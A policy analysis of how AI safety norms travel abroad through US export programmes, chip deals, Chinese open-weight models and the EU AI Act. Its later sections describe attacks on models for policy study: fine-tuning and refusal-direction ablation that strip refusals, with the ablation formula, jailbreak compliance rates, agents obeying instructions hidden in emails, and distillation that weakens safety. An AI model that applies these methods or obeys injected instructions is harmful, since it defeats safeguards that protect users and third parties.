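The United States promotes sales of the whole AI stack through one programme and controls exports of its most advanced chips through a separate licensing system. The export programme sets few conditions on conduct, and most conditions apply to chip exports. In the nuclear trade, by contrast, one agreement with the buyer's government covers both the sale and the inspections.

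### The order and the call for proposals

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. It directed the Commerce Department to invite consortia of companies to offer complete AI packages. It also put the State Department in charge of coordinating government finance for them, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

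The call for proposals, in the Federal Register (2026), ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Each package had to cover five layers:

1. Chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security and cybersecurity measures for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or government administration.

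A buyer doesn't have to take all five. The call was for "pre-set" consortia, which offer a standing package that isn't designed for a particular customer. An American company had to lead each consortium.

Other ownership rules were looser. Commerce wanted at least 51 percent of the hardware's value to be American, but could accept less. The owner of an AI model normally had to be at least 51 percent American-owned, but a consortium could use an open-weight model from a friendly country if an American-owned company deployed, secured and supported it. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" could supply the models or hardware for its home market. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the models in a package for France. Chinese companies could not be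 members, subcontractors or local partners, and no package could include a Chinese open-weight model.

In return, American officials present the chosen packages to foreign buyers, review their export licence applications sooner and refer them to government lenders. None of this guarantees a licence or a loan, so the value of financing, *f* in the adoption rule, is still unknown for most buyers. China Eximbank offered Kenya a loan together with the railway, but an American consortium may have only a referral to a lender.

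The Commerce Department received 78 applications for the US AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. But GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more.

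### The first 33 packages

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia for the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current name for AI. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several of the 19 lead more than one consortium.

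*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce, a business software company, supplies its cloud platform, data management from its Informatica business, and AI agents that run on its own or other companies' models. Much of the package consists of existing products with a government endorsement.

A chosen consortium gets government support but not a contract. On 30 November the Commerce Department opened a second route, for "on-demand" consortia that form around a particular deal. They need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, which should suit a government that already has data centres or prefers its own models.

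### What "standards" means

American officials often mention standards when they describe the programme, but they rarely define them. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), William Kimmitt, the official responsible for the programme, spoke of building the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". MeriTalk reported that the White House listed standards among the contents of a package, although they are not one of the order's five layers. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, called for deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

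The call for proposals is more specific, and the standards it names concern cybersecurity. Applicants had to describe their privacy and security measures and state which American cybersecurity standards, or which comparable framework suited to the target country, these would meet. The call gives two examples from NIST, the American standards agency. The Cybersecurity Framework helps an organisation find its weak points, protect them, detect attacks and recover. Special Publication 800-53B lists the minimum security controls, such as limits on who can log in, for systems of different sensitivity.

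These standards protect an AI system from attackers but do not address whether the model would help somebody attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The call does not require consortia to test models for such abilities, report serious incidents to the buyer or anyone else, or let an outside body evaluate the models. Applicants had to disclose who owned them and describe how they would comply with export controls. Those rules keep Chinese suppliers out of the packages and help keep chips out of China, but do not govern how a model behaves.

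Officials could still ask about model testing in a particular case, because they may consider other ways of reducing national security risks. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* says the call gives them wide latitude and sets no scoring formula. But a buyer cannot assume that a model passed a safety test just because Commerce chose the package.

The order is also vague about "governance models", but it directs the State Department to support "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries and to look for foreign rules that make American products less competitive. A law requiring safety tests before an AI system goes on sale could be such a rule. If American diplomats opposed it, the programme would slow the spread of safety testing as a condition of market access. Whether they would oppose it depends on how they interpret the instruction, since a government can favour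 innovation and still require tests.

### The Gulf deals

The United States has attached more demanding conditions to AI chip exports to the Gulf states. An early agreement concerned G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. American officials worried about G42's links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware.

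In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that covered security and the responsible use of AI. They announced the agreement but did not publish its text. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises, which would be easier to enforce abroad than a judgment from an Emirati court.

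This agreement covered more of the buyer's conduct than the later chip deals appear to. But it relied on Microsoft to act against a customer it partly owned, and outsiders could not read G42's promises.

The United States and the UAE made a larger deal in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. They agreed on a planned five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and fund data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

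During the same trip, Saudi Arabia announced chip purchases through Humain, a new state-owned AI company. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States, and the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions.

A deal with Qatar followed on 23 November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and two-thirds are for data centres that American companies operate there. The conditions cover customer identity checks and physical and remote access to the chips. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, will monitor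 compliance. Commerce describes the conditions as similar to those in its earlier deals in the region.

| Deal | Who promised what | Who checks | Announced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | G42 promised to follow agreed rules on security and responsible AI | Microsoft | Damages through arbitration |
| UAE, May 2025 | The government promised to prevent diversion and fund American data centres | Not announced in detail | None |
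| G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 | Both companies must meet security and reporting conditions | BIS | None |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Chip users must control access and check customers' identities | BIS | None |

Breaches can still be punished even though no penalty has been announced. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and prison for deliberate violations. The government can also refuse further licences, which may worry a Gulf state more than a fine would.

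That threat shrinks with each shipment. If Qatar receives its chips in three equal shipments and BIS finds a breach after the first, it can still withhold 200,000 chips. After the last, it has nothing left to withhold under this deal. But new generations of chips are much faster, so a buyer that wants to keep up will soon need another licence. This gives the United States another chance to enforce its conditions, as long as nobody else sells chips that are nearly as good. In mobile telephony and television, by contrast, a new generation gave buyers a chance to leave their supplier.

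The chance of finding a breach (*π* in the compliance rule) depends on the kind of breach. Inspectors can count chips, but they have a harder time discovering that a customer registered in Singapore is renting them for a company in Beijing, because the chips can be used over the internet without leaving the building.

These conditions mostly control who uses the chips, and much less what they use them for. A customer that passes the identity check could train a dangerous model without breaking any condition Commerce has described. The chips also do not come with American models or their safeguards. QAI could use its 100,000 chips to run an American model, a Chinese open-weight model or its own. The UAE already develops its own open-weight models, including the Falcon series.

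### Penalties for countries as well as companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security.

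The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. This makes the penalty *m* much larger, because a government that does not police its data centres could lose trade unrelated to AI.

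Malaysia was on the new list even though it had already tightened its own rules. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. American pressure had thus brought the norm against diversion into Malaysian law, even though the norm mainly serves American security.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that American-owned companies can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian ministry may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American cloud company in São Paulo than to help a Brazilian company buy the same chips. The Qatari deal and the reported Emirati quota also favour American operators. BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but favouring them makes the host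 country more dependent on them.

The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That rule would have capped chip exports to most countries and controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. Its main purpose was to keep technology secure, and it did not create a general duty to test models for dangerous abilities.

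### Safeguards in hosted models

American safety norms reach foreign users more directly through hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. If a user in Nairobi asks for help making a nerve agent, the developer has trained the model to refuse, and separate software may also block the question or the answer. If the user keeps trying, the provider may detect the pattern and close the account.

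| Safeguard | What the customer can change |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Instructions and further training can weaken them, but the customer cannot edit the model directly |
| Filters on questions and answers | Customers can often adjust some settings, while removing a filter may need the provider's approval |
| Monitoring for misuse | Usually nothing, although some approved customers can opt out of parts of it |
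| Account suspension | Nothing, except by appealing or moving to another provider |

Customers of Microsoft's service for OpenAI models can negotiate how its safeguards apply to them. The service's filters grade hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content by severity, and customers can choose stricter or looser settings. Microsoft may let approved customers turn filters off, and may exempt them from staff review of their prompts. A government handling secret documents has good reason to ask for the exemption from review, but granting it makes abuse by that government harder to detect.

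Further training, called fine-tuning, can undo more of the developer's work. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove many of GPT-3.5's refusals, using ten harmful examples and spending less than 20 cents. A provider can screen training examples for harmful content, and it keeps control of the other safeguards. With an open-weight model, the user can remove those too.

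Providers can suspend service to governments too. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its business records, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and cut the unit off from some storage and AI services in September. But Microsoft enforced its own rule only after journalists had exposed the breach, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data before the cutoff.

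The companies decide how strict these safeguards are. Google, for instance, dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The exports programme does not require companies to keep any particular safeguard, so a third country could sign a contract for a model with strict safeguards and the developer could later relax its policy. The programme also allows open-weight models, so not every package has to use hosted ones.

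### The case for the programme

The American government argues that other countries will build their AI systems on somebody's technology, and that using American technology would strengthen alliances and reduce dependence on China. The programme could also help a ministry that lacks the staff to choose chips, models and security software separately. GPPi expects that American government support could bring buyers good technology and favourable financing.

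There is also a safety argument for American AI exports, which the order and the call do not make. A hosted American model comes with monitoring and a provider that can cut off dangerous users, while an open-weight model does not. This is an advantage in a country with no AI regulator. But the advantage comes from hosting, so an American open-weight model would lack it and a hosted model from another country might have it.

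Some critics doubt that the programme will change much. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. GPPi also notes that American AI companies already seem able to sell abroad without help. If so, the programme would not increase the spread of either technology or norms.

### Dependence without safety rules

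A more serious objection is that the programme makes other countries dependent on American suppliers without giving them safety rules in return. The claim about dependence seems right. A government that buys all five layers from one consortium would have to replace its cloud, data systems and applications, and retrain the people who run them, in order to leave. Changing only the model behind an application is often much easier. The on-demand route could make leaving easier by letting countries buy layers separately.

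Hosted models also let Washington apply pressure faster than chips do, because a provider can cut off access at once. GPPi reports that the United States recently imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and later lifted them. It also warns that Washington could offer restricted technology only to countries that buy American products in the other layers.

The second part of the objection is right about the programme's terms but not about every product. Hosted models do come with safeguards, but the company provides them, and the American government has not promised that they will continue.

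Commerce could require the sellers to give buyers their test results and tell them about serious incidents. The leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, so the added burden would be fairly small. One defence of the programme is that strict safety conditions would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Conditions on buyers could do that, but these rules would require nothing of buyers and would give them a reason to prefer the American offer. The Gulf deals also show that buyers will accept demanding conditions when they badly want the chips, though the United States used that bargaining power mainly to keep the chips away from China.

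### Europe and other buyers

GPPi expects much of the American effort to go to large markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and does not see Europe as the main target. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to two of those three countries. American trade officials could offer a Brazilian buyer a package while BIS is still deciding whether the chips may leave the United States, although a place in the programme should speed up the review.

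GPPi recommends that Europe decide which layers to build at home, which to share with countries in a similar position, and where to accept dependence. Supporting suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese would give Europe more freedom, but it would cost more and, for now, mean using less capable technology. European companies could also gain from the programme. Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens, SAP and Schneider Electric showed interest when Commerce asked for comments. In June 2026, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, a separate American initiative on supply chains.

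American officials have noticed the demand for independence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the programme in April as sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Brazil's ministers used similar language when they adopted a television system built around the American ATSC 3.0 standard. But a broadcaster can keep transmitting with that standard if relations with Washington break down, while a ministry that uses a hosted American model depends every day on the company's servers and the American government's permission.

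## Chinese AI models and infrastructure abroad

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model keeps a working copy whatever the developer or its government later decides. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for hosted use. The price *p* in the adoption rule is close to zero, so the buyer doesn't need a loan.

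Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a range of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download. Few developers of downloadable models also publish their training data and code, so people who download a model usually cannot find out what it was trained on.

### How much the world uses Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. The table shows other measures of use.

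| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads to March 2026 | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | Where the downloaders were, and whether they used the model |
| New models adapted from existing ones, February 2026 | 70 percent started from a Chinese model | Whether anyone used the adapted model |
| Open-model traffic on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7 percent went to Chinese models | Closed models, and anyone who runs a model privately |
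| DeepSeek's estimated market share, late 2025 | 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba | Products that run on DeepSeek under another name |

A download is any request for a model's files, so download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A test program that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Small models make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Among large models, two American ones, from OpenAI and Nvidia, drew 17 to 20 times the usual number of downloads for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 drew well below the usual number.

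Totals also depend on which models the researchers count. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. At the monthly rate Lambert and Brand recorded in February, Qwen would have had only about 920 million downloads in six months, so Alibaba may count kinds of models that they leave out. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41 percent, and notes that about half of all downloads on the site are of models whose makers have no clear home country.

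OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models, measures actual use. But its figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, and its customers are mostly programmers who like to switch between models.

Microsoft (2026) comes closest to showing where users live. It estimates AI use in each country using anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for population, internet access and the mix of devices. ClickOrlando (2026) reports from the study that DeepSeek's use remained low in North America and Europe. DeepSeek did best where American services face restrictions and where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies, so many of its users had little choice.

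Companies in rich countries use Chinese models too, often without their customers knowing. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from the American investment firm a16z that about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Chatham House argues that Britain should not copy any American ban on Chinese models, because the cost would fall on companies that can't afford the fees charged by the largest American developers.

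Chinese companies clearly lead in open models. Downloads and OpenRouter's open-model shares leave out closed models such as ChatGPT, so they do not show who leads in AI use as a whole.

### Huawei's chips and Malaysia's retraction

Chinese AI chips have spread much less. On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first outside China to run Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. A local company, Skyvast, would install 3,000 units by 2026 and run a DeepSeek model on them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the full Chinese stack had arrived.

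The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Malaysia's trade ministry called the project a private venture that the government had not endorsed. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Six days before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Nobody has shown that the warning caused the retraction. But Malaysia's data centres depended on Nvidia chips, and losing those would have cost the country far more than 3,000 Huawei units were worth.

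Huawei also had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. The preliminary deal with the UAE alone would have allowed 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips also takes work, because most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to adapt that software before it runs well on Ascend.

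Chinese cloud companies avoid some of this difficulty by renting out computing power. Alibaba opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025 and later announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. When customers use Qwen through Alibaba's cloud, Alibaba hosts the model and can apply the same kinds of safeguards as an American provider.

A country can use a Chinese model without Chinese chips or a Chinese cloud. When an American government agency tested a leading Chinese model in 2026, it ran the model on Nvidia chips.

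### China's rules for AI services at home

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the Chinese public. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require any service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

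China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and stealing trade secrets. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

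These tests are an evaluation norm with a penalty, since a company that fails them cannot launch. But they mostly concern what a chatbot may say, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee published in September 2024, is broader and covers misuse of AI for weapons and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. A September 2025 revision covers loss of control in more detail, proposes grading risks by severity, and warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it. The framework is guidance, with no penalty for ignoring it.

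Chinese institutes and companies have also written rules for AI models' most dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and several other dangers. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against it and found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

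| Chinese rule | Who must follow it | Effect on a model someone downloads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and content tests | Companies serving the public in China | No legal force, but any training done to pass the tests remains in the model |
| Labels on AI-generated content (September 2025) | Services and platforms in China | A foreign operator need not add the labels |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody, as it is guidance | Only what the developer chose to do before release |
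| Institute frameworks and company commitments | Companies that volunteer | The same |

One Chinese developer changed how it released a model because of such risks. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning the flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent against 78 percent for Mythos 5.

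Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security checks and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It also promised to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

Z.ai's limited early access resembled Anthropic's scheme for Mythos, though no American law or contract required it. The company was seeking customers among Western developers, so a reputation for care may have been worth more to it than releasing two weeks earlier. In the compliance rule, this would mean that *d* was larger than *k*. But limits on verified users apply only to people using Z.ai's own service, and the weights are now public.

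### What travels with the weights

People who download an open-weight model get its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Any refusals the developer trained into the model are stored in the weights, so they come with the download, but the filters and monitoring used on a hosted model do not. The developer can publish a filter separately, but the person running the model can leave it out. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can delete its Hugging Face page but not the copies people have already downloaded.

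Licences do little to prevent harmful use. DeepSeek and Z.ai release their main models under terms that allow almost any use. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids many harmful uses, but Meta cannot see what happens on a private computer, so *π*, the chance of catching a breach, is close to zero.

Further training can remove refusals, as the GPT-3.5 experiment in the previous section showed, and owners of the weights have an even simpler method. Arditi and colleagues described it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents the request as a long list of numbers, *x*. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is a direction, *r*, that marks a request as something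 to refuse. They then removed that part of every list:

*x′ = x − (r·x)r*

With two numbers instead of thousands, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (5, 5), then *r·x* = 7 and *x′* = *x* − 7*r* = (0.8, −0.6). Because *x′* has no component along *r*, the model has lost the signal to refuse. The method worked on all 13 open models the researchers tried, including Qwen and Llama, and barely affected their other abilities. A user can make the change permanent by editing the weights, then share the modified model.

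Political restrictions spread in the same way. DeepSeek's weights can run on a user's own machine, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes its censorship as apparently built into the model. In an American government test, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party positions in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models.

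The restrictions can be much weaker in languages other than Chinese. CAISI, the agency that ran both tests, found in November 2025 that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A government in Peru or Egypt that used these companies' models would therefore get fewer of China's speech restrictions than users in China do. Users can also remove the restrictions by retraining a model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided.

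Whoever hosts a model can put safeguards back. Microsoft offers DeepSeek R1 on its cloud with its own content filters, although it bans its employees from using DeepSeek's app. The host's country and policies therefore matter more to the everyday safety of a downloaded model than the developer's do.

### American tests of Chinese models

In its first large evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past refusals), compared with 8 percent for American models.

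CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. An attacker can hide instructions for an agent in an email. Agents running the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey such instructions, and in simulations they sent out fake emails and users' passwords.

Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks tried against the model succeeded. An automated system that invented new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak.

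But when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters, but it tested the American models with their filters on. The tests fairly compare what customers get from a downloaded model and from a hosted service. They do not show how well each company trained its model to refuse, or how safe Z.ai's own service is.

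CAISI estimates overall ability in a way that lets it compare models tested on different tasks. It gives each model an ability level *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the odds of success depend only on *θ − δ*. A 400-point increase in ability multiplies those odds by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

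CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers could not train on them.

CAISI also has a national interest in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first report by saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's choice of tests also shows this interest, since it measures how often models repeat the Chinese government's positions but not how often they repeat the American government's.

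But the agency has also published results that favour Chinese companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

### Other testers and American open models

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not complete the most serious kind of attack in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network with nobody defending it, K3 broke all the way through in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

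UK AISI found in its own tests that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a leading American model from February on narrow hacking tasks. Such abilities can therefore become available for download within months of appearing in a closed model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These findings from two allied governments' institutes support CAISI's warnings about hacking, but they provide less evidence about how Chinese models compare with American open-weight ones.

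The best evidence on that question is older and comes from companies. In January 2025 the American network company Cisco used an automated jailbreak to make 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek R1 complied with all of them and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 with 96 percent, while OpenAI's closed o1-preview complied with 26 percent. In a second Cisco study that November, attacks carried out over long conversations succeeded against the French model Mistral Large 2 in 93 percent of attempts and against one of Google's small open models in 26 percent. Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains from alarming results, but that doesn't explain why American and European models did so badly. The developer's priorities seem to matter more than its nationality.

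American developers can also test how dangerous a model could become without its safeguards before they release it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. This test was more useful than measuring refusals, because the refusals in gpt-oss are as easy to remove as those in Qwen. But OpenAI ran the test voluntarily, and a foreign government cannot assume that the next American developer will do the same.

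### Distillation

Behaviour can also cross between American and Chinese systems through distillation, which means training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. The developer collects the teacher's answers and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely, usually by minimising

*L = −Σ log P(yₜ)*

where *P(yₜ)* is the probability that the student gives to each successive piece of the teacher's answer. The student learns whatever the chosen answers contain. If they include polite refusals, it will learn to refuse, but a developer who wants better mathematics has no reason to collect refusals.

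Chinese developers commonly train their models on the answers of US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of such copying in a memo to Congress in February 2026, according to written testimony by Mahmood.

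A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering and data. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found that borrowing also goes the other way, with well-known American developers now building products on Chinese open models. Those products start with whatever refusals and political restrictions the Chinese developer trained into the model.

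Safeguards on American models may limit which abilities Chinese developers can copy from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the American services blocked requests for attack code, leaving a Chinese developer with few good examples to copy.

There is less evidence that safety behaviour is copied, and most of it suggests that distillation weakens refusals. The Shanghai researchers found their Qwen model slightly less safe after training it on o1's answers, and blamed the lack of safety examples in the training data. In their 2023 experiments, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues also trained a Llama model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary, harmless answers from an OpenAI model. The Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent to about 16 percent.

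The same happened when a Chinese model was used to train an American one. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama on answers from its R1 model, and *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that the resulting model was less safe than the original Llama model.

A student model can also pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, and harmful tendencies spread in the same way. But this generally worked only when both models started from the same weights. GPT and Qwen started from different weights, so a Chinese developer that wants an American model's refusals has to include them in the training data deliberately.

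## The EU AI Act outside Europe

The European Union supplies few of the leading chips or models in either the American or the Chinese AI stack. But about 450 million people live there, and a developer that wants them as customers has to follow EU law. If the developer follows the same rules everywhere, people in Nairobi or Lima get a European safety norm with an American or Chinese product. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU shapes much of global commerce in this way, without relying on international institutions or other countries' cooperation.

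### How the Brussels effect works

The effect depends on five conditions. The market must be too valuable for companies to abandon. Its regulators must have the skill and power to enforce rules. Its politicians must want strict rules, because a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change. The rules must target something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, making a separate version for other markets must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

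*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside Europe, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates both from extraterritorial reach, in which EU law binds a foreign company for what it does in Europe. For example, an American developer must follow EU rules for its French users, and the de facto effect begins when it gives its Kenyan users the same treatment.

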